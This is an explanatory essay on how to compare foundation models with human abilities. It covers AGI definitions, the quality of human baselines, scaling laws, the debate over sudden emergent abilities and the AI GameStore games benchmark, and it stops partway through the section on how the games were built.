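# Whether Foundation Models Will Match Human Abilities, and How to Tell

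## What "comparable to humans" can mean

A foundation model is trained on very broad data, and people can then adapt or prompt it to do many different tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in a Stanford University report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, because they wanted a name for something unfinished that others build on. Much of the training needs no human labelling. A developer hides a word in a sentence, the model predicts it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the next prediction is a little better. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a model that can translate, summarise or write code, though nobody built it specifically for any of those tasks.

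Scale is the amount of computation, data and parameters used in training. The word also covers the computation a model uses while answering. Bommasani and colleagues attributed the growth in scale to better hardware, a network design called the Transformer that makes good use of that hardware, and a much larger supply of training text. The speed and memory of graphics processors had increased tenfold in four years. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. GPT-3 could take on a new task from a written description, an ability that OpenAI had neither specifically trained for nor expected.

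Because of that surprise, the Stanford group treated future capabilities as an open question. If new abilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow, a list of what today's model can do is a poor guide to what the next one will do. The group also wrote that nobody clearly understood what even the existing models could do.

Five years later, some people in the industry consider the question settled. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that artificial general intelligence (AGI, the usual name for AI with human-like breadth) had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the announcement premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind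 co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. New test results alone will not resolve this kind of disagreement, because the people involved may be comparing AI with humans in different ways.

### The five parts of a comparison

"Human-level" is an incomplete expression, rather as "far" is. It needs a set of tasks, a group of people, a percentile within that group, the conditions (time, tools, practice, cost) and a score. Written as a formula, the claim that a model M is comparable to people is

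s(M, T, C) ≥ Q_q(H, T, C)

where s(M, T, C) is the model's score on tasks T under conditions C, and Q_q(H, T, C) is the q-th percentile of the scores that people in group H get on the same tasks under the same conditions. With q = 50 the model has to reach the median person. With q = 99 it has to match nearly the best.

Suppose a model is tested on a national newspaper's crossword. Let T be fifty puzzles printed after the model's training ended, H the readers who solve the crossword every week, q the median, C thirty minutes a puzzle without dictionary or internet, and s the share of squares filled in correctly. If the median reader gets 85% of the squares and the model gets 90%, the model is comparable to a typical regular solver. Changing these definitions can change the result for the same model. If q is raised to the 95th percentile, where readers might fill 99% of squares, the model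 fails. If H becomes all adults, many of whom would fill in very few squares, it passes easily. If everyone can use a search engine, the readers may catch up. And if s counts only puzzles finished without a mistake, a model that gets 90% of squares could score zero.

Real groups of people differ as much as the imaginary ones. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), 46 people in the same session, with the same instructions, each played 100 rounds of a game in which guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Individual success rates ranged from about 37% to 77%, with most players between 55% and 67%. A model that won 60% of its rounds would be far better than some of these people and far worse than others.

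Researchers also seldom test the group that readers have in mind. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that "human" scores often come from whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They propose rating each question at a level L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that could answer it. With base B = 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and one that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested a sample of all humanity, so they have a language model estimate the worldwide rate from a known group's results and demographics. The estimates were close when they checked them against subgroups with known results, but estimates for the whole world are still extrapolations.

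Percentiles are often less exact than they look. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems) built on a detective game, places OpenAI's GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. The comparison used five people and 37 questions. Accounting for these small samples and the variation between runs, the 95% interval extends from the 86th percentile to the 100th. For a second model, placed at the 53rd percentile, it extends from 0 to 91.

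Test conditions are the easiest part of a human comparison to leave out. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from images, describes them in full. Thirty adults did 60 items on laptops with no time limit. They could zoom in on the pictures but could not use calculators, AI, internet search, scratch drawings or each other's help, and they said they had never seen the tasks before. *StateSight* scored people and models by the same exact-match rule, but reported the human results separately from the models' main results because the models had answered 300 items under a different prompt.

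A comparison with humans can also include cost. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, at $1.90 a task, while the human testers had received $5 a task plus a show-up fee of $115 to $150. Comparing them at equal cost could give a different result from comparing them at equal accuracy.

Tools raise a harder problem, since models are rarely used without them. The harness is the software around a model that feeds it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the model and harness together because people use the whole system. They admit that this is awkward, like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The harness can make a large difference to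 scores. AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another.

Models get a form of practice through contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or later knowledge in their training data. This is something like seeing the exam paper beforehand, so Burnell and colleagues ask for private tests that no developer has seen.

A test is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. Researchers then write a harder test. As Romero and colleagues point out, the old human result does not carry over to the new test, so someone has to recruit people again.

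This variety has led some to give up on the phrase. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot define anything in theory, because there is no agreed distribution of tasks, no agreed way of adding up abilities and no fixed budget of resources. This seems right as an objection to a single all-purpose definition. It applies less to a particular comparison that specifies all five parts, because such a comparison is either true or false, even if it is narrow.

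### How good the human baselines are

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the model. It is the right-hand side of the formula, so a careless baseline spoils the comparison however well the model was tested. In *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew recommendations for designing, running and reporting baselines from the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation. They turned the recommendations into a checklist and used it to assess 115 published human baselines for foundation models.

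According to the plain-language summary of *Position*, most of the comparisons were not very trustworthy. Many studies tested too few people, and in others the people and the models turned out to be doing different tasks. Romero and colleagues, including Kevin Wei, add convenience samples and missing estimates of uncertainty to the faults that the review documented.

A percentile estimated from a small sample of people is imprecise. If a model beats 24 out of 30 people, the natural estimate is the 80th percentile, but a rough 95% interval runs from about the 66th to the 94th. That interval assumes the 30 people are a random draw from the group of interest, which volunteers seldom are.

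Mismatched tasks are the more serious fault, because recruiting more people does not fix them. If people answer a 60-item selection and the model answers a 300-item set, or if people read a short instruction and the model reads a long one with worked examples, then T or C differs between the two sides and the inequality is not a like-for-like comparison.

Weak statistics are common in benchmarks generally, including those with no human baseline. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) cites a separate review of 445 benchmarks from leading venues, which found that only 16.0% did any statistical testing. The news site The Decoder reported from the same body of work that about 39% relied on convenience sampling, meaning they used test material because it was easy to get. It gave the example of questions from an exam that forbids calculators. Their numbers are chosen to make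 the arithmetic easy, so they are a poor test of how well a model does harder arithmetic.

Part of the remedy is disclosure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, but its items on human baselines would suit almost any subject. Under the standard, a report should say who the people were, how the testers recruited them and elicited their performance, how they scored, and how their test differed from the AI's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues, citing Wei and colleagues, want to prevent a common failing in which reports place a model "above human average" without saying how expert those humans were.

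### The standards in use

Definitions of AGI specify the five parts differently, and most leave some out. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, and Legg coined it independently in 2001.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to put a number on how AI compares with humans. Its standard is the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth up to ten points, for a total of 100. The list draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups based on a century of test results.

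GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. OpenAI has since released newer models, but the breakdown is still instructive. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, seven points out of ten in on-the-spot reasoning, four in vision and, like GPT-4, none for storing new long-term memories. This is an uneven profile, in which a model beats experts at some tasks and fails others that most people find easy.

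A total score hides that pattern. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the score is a plain average and proposes another way of combining the ten abilities. Under the plain average, a system that was perfect in nine abilities but couldn't retain anything new would score 90%, though an employer would be unlikely to consider a person with that profile 90% as capable as a typical colleague. Hendrycks and colleagues do limit their claims by leaving out physical skills and saying that the score does not directly predict automation.

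Burnell and colleagues also divide cognition into ten parts, but their list is different (it includes attention, awareness of one's own thinking, and social cognition), and they score systems differently. They would test a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, give people and systems the same instructions, answer format and tools, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each ability. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample. One at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in it, though they warn that no practical sample contains the full range of human ability. In the formula's terms, they do not set a value for q and report the whole profile.

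ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles and games, sets the standard as a system that can acquire new skills as efficiently as people do. This follows François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill at unfamiliar tasks. A high score on a familiar task may only reflect extensive practice, and a model can have had more practice than a person could get in a lifetime, so the score itself has to account for efficiency. ARC Prize cautions that even a saturated ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that AGI exists.

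The two best-known definitions of AGI from Google DeepMind's founders differ in how much they require. Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, means a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive abilities humans can", as quoted in The News International's *New AGI benchmark*, and would look for the kind of originality that produced general relativity. Shane Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* describes his proposed test, in which the system must pass every typical human task and then teams of people with full access must search for months without finding a weak point.

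In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus accuses Legg of lowering the standard for AGI. Marcus says that "better than typical human performance" on tasks people can typically do is a subtle redefinition of what the two had discussed in public a year earlier. Legg used nearly the same words in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he spoke of the cognitive things "that people can typically do, possibly more". Whether or not the definition changed, Minimal AGI is a much lower standard than Hassabis's, and a system could meet it years earlier.

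| Standard | Tasks | People | Percentile | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tests of ten broad abilities | Well-educated adults | Not stated | Left to the tester | Average over the ten |
| Burnell and colleagues | Private tests of ten abilities | Representative adults with secondary schooling | Reported for each ability | Same instructions, format and tools | Share of people outperformed |
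| ARC Prize | Unfamiliar puzzles and games | Human testers | Median, in ARC-AGI-3 | No instructions, in ARC-AGI-3 | Efficiency in learning |
| Hassabis | Everything human minds can do | All people, including the most gifted | The very top | Not stated | Not stated |
| Legg's Minimal AGI | Tasks most people can do | Typical people | About the median | Months of search for weak points | No failure found |

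Other definitions are looser. Some months before the September announcement, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here. He counted an AI agent as AGI if it created a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, a definition that R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* calls modest. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how much the choice of definition matters. It tests one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against six families of definition. The definition based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on levels of capability, psychological testing and skill acquisition did not. The economic definition could give no answer without evidence of machines replacing labour, and the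 last position rejected the yes-or-no question. The evidence was the same throughout, so the differences came from the definitions. One person chose and scored them, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may well have changed since.

### The argument that models are already there

The best-known argument that AI already matches humans is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026). They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They consider it unfair to also require that a machine know everything or master every field, since no person does, or that it think like people or surpass them. It does need enough breadth, across areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and enough depth in each.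 They concede that there is no sharp line for "enough" and rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

In an account for the University of California, Erika Johnson sets out three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a separate San Diego study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues argue that the leading models had met the lower two tiers, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much less evidence.

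They answer most objections by pointing to a person who has the same shortcoming and whom nobody would call unintelligent. They compare models' confident falsehoods to people's false memories, and models' lack of a body to the situation of Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reproduces their reply to the objection that models need vast amounts of data to learn, which is that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level is as good at chess as a player who reached it in one.

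Chen and colleagues disagree with ARC Prize on that last reply. The ten years are irrelevant if the score measures how well someone plays now, but a score for how fast someone learns a new game would depend entirely on them.

In a published reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI had always meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues replaced this with good results on known tests. Developers train models on those tests, or on material that closely resembles them, so the scores overstate how well a model will do when the situation changes slightly. They also cite an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often classified sources the same way people did, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while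 the models gave confident verdicts.

Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite studies from 2023 which found that AI could reliably do few of the tasks in a typical job, but these predate the models in dispute. They also cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that depends on how firms adopt the technology as well as on what it can do. The point about unfamiliar tasks does not depend on this evidence. It concerns T, and researchers can test it with fresh tasks.

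Other critics objected to the reasoning itself. Eryk Salvaggio argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) that it is circular, because engineers designed language models to produce the outward signs of thought, so those signs cannot serve as the test. Daniel Story, one of the philosophers who commented at Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks humans can do, but then call it bias towards humans to demand that AGI handle tasks involving movement. This looks like a mistake, since it changes T partway through the argument. Chen and colleagues make a strong case that models match an ordinary individual on questions a person can pose and answer in text, but their evidence covers too little of what people do with their minds to support "almost all".

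Tim Maudlin's objection, in the same discussion, would apply however wide the range. He argues that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence, because a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible question, could pass any typed test and nobody would call it intelligent. Chen and colleagues answer that behaviour is all we go on with one another. Maudlin replies that we also know that other people are human and have normal human brains. The formula cannot settle this disagreement, because it compares only performance, not how a system produces it. It does bear on the practical version of the worry, that a model has stored the answers to a particular test. The remedy in that case is to set questions written after the model's training ended.

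## Do new abilities appear suddenly with scale?

Forecasts that models will match people usually extrapolate from how models have improved with scale. These forecasts are more reliable if abilities grow gradually than if they appear suddenly, and researchers have disagreed since 2022 about which happens. Much of the argument concerns the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark (BIG-bench), a collection of tests.

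### BIG-bench and its human raters

BIG-bench appeared in 2022 with 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. The authors believed the tasks were beyond the language models of the time. The subjects range from linguistics and childhood development to physics, software and film recommendations, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024). Each task has a preferred metric, rescaled so that 0 means poor performance and 100 means very good. The best models of 2022 averaged less than 20. The calibration assumes that human experts would score close to 100, but this is not a measured result.

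The measured scores came from human raters, whom *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as a team of relevant experts who checked that the problems made sense and also provided the human baseline. The average rater's score is the mean over the people who tried a task, and the best rater's score is the highest among them. Recruiting more raters of the same kind makes the average more precise but does not tend to raise or lower it. It can raise the best score but cannot lower it, so the best score partly reflects how many people took part.

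A smaller set of 23 tasks, called BIG-Bench Hard, shows most clearly how models compared with the average human rater. The tasks include working out dates, evaluating logical expressions and judging what caused an event. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the selection rules. Each task needed at least 103 examples, a human-rater score, and either multiple-choice or exact-match scoring, and the best reported model had to score no higher than the average rater. The models of 2022 had therefore not overtaken the average rater on these tasks when asked for an answer directly. The last rule also implies that models had already overtaken the average rater on some of the other tasks.

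GPT-4 later equalled or beat the human score on 17 of the 23 tasks, and newer models score close to the maximum on many of them. BIG-bench is now mainly useful as a record of how scores rose as models grew.

### Training loss falls smoothly

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model assigned that token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it assigned 0.9. Training lowers the average loss over a large amount of text.

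According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Rosenfeld and colleagues discovered in 2020 that loss follows a power law in both parameters and data, and Kaplan and colleagues soon named such patterns scaling laws. The most widely used form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became. Researchers find the constants by fitting the curve to models they have already trained.

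Training computation C is roughly proportional to N times D. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Small-Scale Experiments* that, as a consequence, if a developer divides a fixed budget between parameters and data in the best way, the part of the loss above E falls steadily, in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). If α and β were both 0.3, the exponent would be −0.15. Ten times the computation would then remove about 29% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss would take about a hundred times the computation.

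Fitting the curve takes care. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data, but Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Developers who had followed the earlier advice had trained their models on too little text. Lourie and colleagues show how easily small experiments can mislead. When they tried four combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) at each model size, they could see no scaling law. They got an accurate one only when they tried 256.

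### The jumps of 2022

Predictable loss does not guarantee predictable abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) collected cases where a task score stayed near chance across many model sizes and then rose well above it. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They argue that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

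"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" describes a BIG-bench arithmetic task with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, until scores jumped at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 training operations. For Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at 68 billion parameters and 10^23 operations.

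Another is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with up to about 5 × 10^23 operations, did no better than chance when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM then scored above chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 operations, with no major change of architecture, so more scale was enough to overcome what had looked like a limit of the design.

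The same ability can appear at different scales in different models, however. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Better data or a better way of splitting numbers into tokens may explain the difference. Jason Wei and colleagues also found no clear rule for which abilities emerge. When they sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand, a fairly low share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent, even though some of the first known examples of emergence were arithmetic problems.

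### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right independently with probability p. An exact-match score gives credit only if all ten are right, which happens with probability p^10. A score that counts wrong tokens falls linearly as p rises.

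| Chance each token is right | Chance all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

When a model improves from 0.5 to 0.8, its exact-match score rises to only 11%. The next improvement, from 0.8 to 0.99, is smaller but raises the score to 90%. On a graph, this looks like a sudden new ability. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that is right once in a thousand tries will most likely score zero on a hundred questions, and a reader may conclude that it cannot do the task at all.

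Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a simplification, but the predictions held up when they tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump became a smooth improvement when they replaced exact match with the number of token edits needed to correct the answer. When they kept exact match but generated many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

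Across BIG-bench as a whole, they found possible emergence under at most five of its 39 preferred metrics by an automatic measure, and under four in a list annotated by hand. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in that list appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is one if the model gives the right option the highest probability and zero otherwise, so a tiny change in probability can raise the score from zero to one. LaMDA's jumps under this metric disappeared when they used the Brier score instead, which measures the squared error of the probabilities.

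The 92% is less decisive than it sounds because exact match and multiple choice are very common ways to score a benchmark, so we would expect many of the jumps to appear there anyway. The experiments that rescore the same answers with a different metric are stronger evidence. Even so, Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

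The smoother metric is better for predicting a change, but the all-or-nothing score may still be the right one for deciding whether a model can replace a person at the task. A bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, and people get no credit for near misses on a multiple-choice exam.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Jason Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six emergent tasks, loss was already improving while accuracy was flat, which fits the argument about scoring. But on three tasks where the model writes out an answer, the jump remained under metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues weaken this defence with simulations in which a small rise in the error rate per token makes BLEU and ROUGE scores fall steeply.

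In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran a more careful test. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same data and compared them by loss instead of size. On eight of twelve datasets, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, models stayed at chance (about 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question) until loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, the threshold remained when they used the Brier score or the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy.

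Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually. The change of metric therefore leaves a bend in the curve more than a leap, but nobody would find that bend by extending the flat part. The threshold of 2.2 is specific to the text and tokens that Du and colleagues used, so another developer could not simply look for the same number.

Some thresholds follow from the design of the network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. No choice of metric can remove that threshold. It is much less clear how many everyday abilities have thresholds of this kind.

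Chance during training can also produce jumps. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), models abruptly learned to copy strings and complete patterns, at points in training that depended on their random starting values. Each ability appeared when the model learned a particular attention pattern, a rule for which earlier tokens to draw on. When the researchers transplanted the attention pattern into an earlier version of the model, the ability appeared early. Larger models learned these attention patterns sooner and more often. If a developer trains only one model of each size, which is usual for expensive models, chance may explain some of the jump in ability between two sizes.

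Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt raise a different objection in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They argue that some models have had more training on the kind of task in the test. This differs from contamination because the model need not have seen the actual questions. After adjusting for this training, they found that emergence largely vanished, including in cases that the choice of metric could not explain. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Lu and colleagues attribute supposed emergent abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt.

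The evidence supports Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that exact-match scoring can make gradual improvement on long answers look sudden. It counts against the stronger view that every jump is an artefact of measurement, because sharp changes do occur in some controlled settings. Calling new abilities in large models "sudden" is often an exaggeration, but they are hard to predict.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

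A practical test is to try forecasting a model's score from the results of weaker models. Average scores across many tasks are the easiest to forecast. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* examined 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, across five orders of magnitude of computation. Overall scores on BIG-bench and MMLU followed a fairly smooth S-curve and were moderately predictable from computation. An average can rise smoothly even if scores on individual tasks jump, provided they jump at different scales.

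One method for forecasting scores on individual tasks uses a model's size to predict its loss on the task, then uses that loss to predict its score. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* reports an average error of 4 percentage points for this method, and under 2 points on four of the tasks, including MMLU. Hu and colleagues handled tiny success rates by sampling answers until one passed. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2024), they predicted the code-writing score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters to within 0.05% before training it. They also found that some abilities grew at an accelerating rate that the standard scaling formula could not fit.

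None of this helps much if every available model still performs at chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) addresses this with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a specific task. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. The researchers fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data, measured how far the point of emergence moved, and extrapolated back to a model with no fine-tuning. In some cases they could predict the point using models trained with a quarter of the computation needed to reach it. That warning is useful, but it covers a fourfold increase in training computation, which is less than the increase from GPT-3 to PaLM, about eightfold according to Jason Wei and colleagues.

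*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* uses about 100 public models from different families instead of training new ones. It treats their benchmark scores as the product of a few underlying capabilities. Several supposedly emergent abilities then follow a smooth S-curve that can be predicted from the results of smaller models. The prediction is easier when some of the models used to fit the curve have already begun to improve than when all of them are still on its flat early part.

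Successes like these may come from tasks on which scores happen to improve predictably. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or improved suddenly. Small changes in setup also mattered. Scores on a test of common-sense questions followed an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another that used different models and a different number of answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho conclude that researchers must check for a scaling law in their own setting before relying on it.

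More recently, researchers have looked inside models for signs that an ability is about to form. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and tried to predict when each would learn induction, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on a simpler component that attends to the previous token. The runs formed this component in almost the same order as they learned induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The component typically formed with about 15% of training still to go before induction appeared.

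The simple rule then failed a test that Howe designed to break it. In an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the model could not learn induction. A rule that combined more of the mechanism gave no false alarms. The method works only when researchers know which mechanism to watch for, and they do not know this for most of the abilities that people compare with their own.

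### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Most of this evidence concerns models that learn by predicting text and then answer directly. Developers now also scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They also let models reason at length before answering. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats these reasoning models separately and describes a shift from carrying out procedures towards planning strategies. An early hint came in the 2022 results, where asking a model to write out intermediate steps worked better than asking for the answer directly only in models trained with more than about 10^23 operations.

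Longer reasoning makes scores harder to predict because it can raise them without changing the original training loss. The model in the table with an 11% chance of a fully correct answer would have about a 69% chance of success (1 − 0.89^10) if it could make ten independent attempts and recognise a correct one. A curve fitted to direct answers would miss that gain. A useful forecast for a reasoning model therefore has to specify the computation spent on answering and any further training, as well as the size of the original training run.

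### Where the human score belongs on the curve

A scaling curve for loss cannot show when a model will match people, because people have no comparable loss. They read and write without assigning a probability to every possible next token. Even a fair comparison of people and models at guessing the next word would not show which were better at multiplication or at judging causes.

A task score can be compared with human performance if people did the same task under the same scoring rule. On BIG-Bench Hard, for example, a forecaster can draw the average human rater's score as a horizontal line and see where the models' curve crosses it. Using the best rater's score instead can change the forecast. If average raters scored 60%, the best scored 100% and the models' curve levelled off at 95%, models would pass the average rater but never match the best. Jason Wei and colleagues warned that an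 ability may emerge and then stop improving before it reaches the desired level. Forecasts that extend a capability score or the doubling of time horizons need a separate human reference.

Even with a human baseline, a small error in a model's predicted score can mean a large error in the predicted amount of computation needed to match it. If the score rises by 8 points for every tenfold increase in computation, an error of 4 points means the model might need about three times as much computation as forecast, or only a third as much.

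## AI GameStore: casual video games played against people

AI GameStore is a benchmark of 100 short video games, each with a human baseline. It was released in February 2026 with results for models from late 2025. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) suggest that a promising way to measure human-like general intelligence in a machine is to compare how well it learns games designed by people for people with how well human players learn them, given the same amount of practice.

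### The Multiverse of Human Games

The AI GameStore paper defines the "Multiverse of Human Games" as every game that people could invent and others could enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create it and pass it on. An older proposal was to test machines in every environment a computer could simulate, but most of those environments would mean nothing to a person.

Children pretend to be doctors or use a block as a phone, and many animals play too. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that play evolved as practice for real problems. Games pass on that practice in a compact form. Strategy games let people practice managing resources, and social deduction games, where players try to spot the liar, let them practice reading other people. If people have built games around nearly every skill they need, a machine that could learn any game as quickly as a person would need nearly all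 of those skills. It also helps that the tasks were chosen by game designers, who wanted ordinary people to be able to learn them, rather than by AI researchers.

The idea of testing a program on unfamiliar games is older than AI GameStore. Researchers in general game playing wanted one program that could play any game from its rules. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Pell's Metagamer could do this for chess-like games in 1992. Stanford University later organised competitions in which programs received the rules in a formal language, and a similar competition for video games followed. In AI GameStore, by contrast, players look at a screen and may have to discover some of the rules themselves.

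Even if games cover many human skills, they may not be a fair sample of them. Games have to be fun, so the skills people use to check a contract or look after a sick relative hardly appear. Games also tend to have clear goals, which much of life lacks. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* contrasts chess with the open-world western *Red Dead Redemption*, where winning is much harder to define. Designers also make more of whatever sells, so how often a skill appears in games may not reflect how much people rely on it.

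### Building the games

Researchers can rarely use commercial games directly, because licences forbid it and the games run on incompatible software and may have appeared in the models' training data. Ying and colleagues therefore built simple versions of the games.

The researchers started with the App Store's top 100 games in each of five categories in 15 countries, 7,500 in all, and added 500 independent games from Steam, an online shop for computer games. They kept only games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the candidates for suitability. A suitable game was playable within a few minutes, was simple enough to write with a JavaScript graphics library, gave a numerical score, and needed little specialist knowledge, which ruled out games like poker. The researchers ended up with 100 games.

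Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from its description. A test script simulated play to find bugs, and the model fixed them. A person then played the game and told the model in ordinary language what to change, until the game was playable and reasonably engaging. Each game took 4.7 rounds of these corrections on average, and the whole process took about half an hour.

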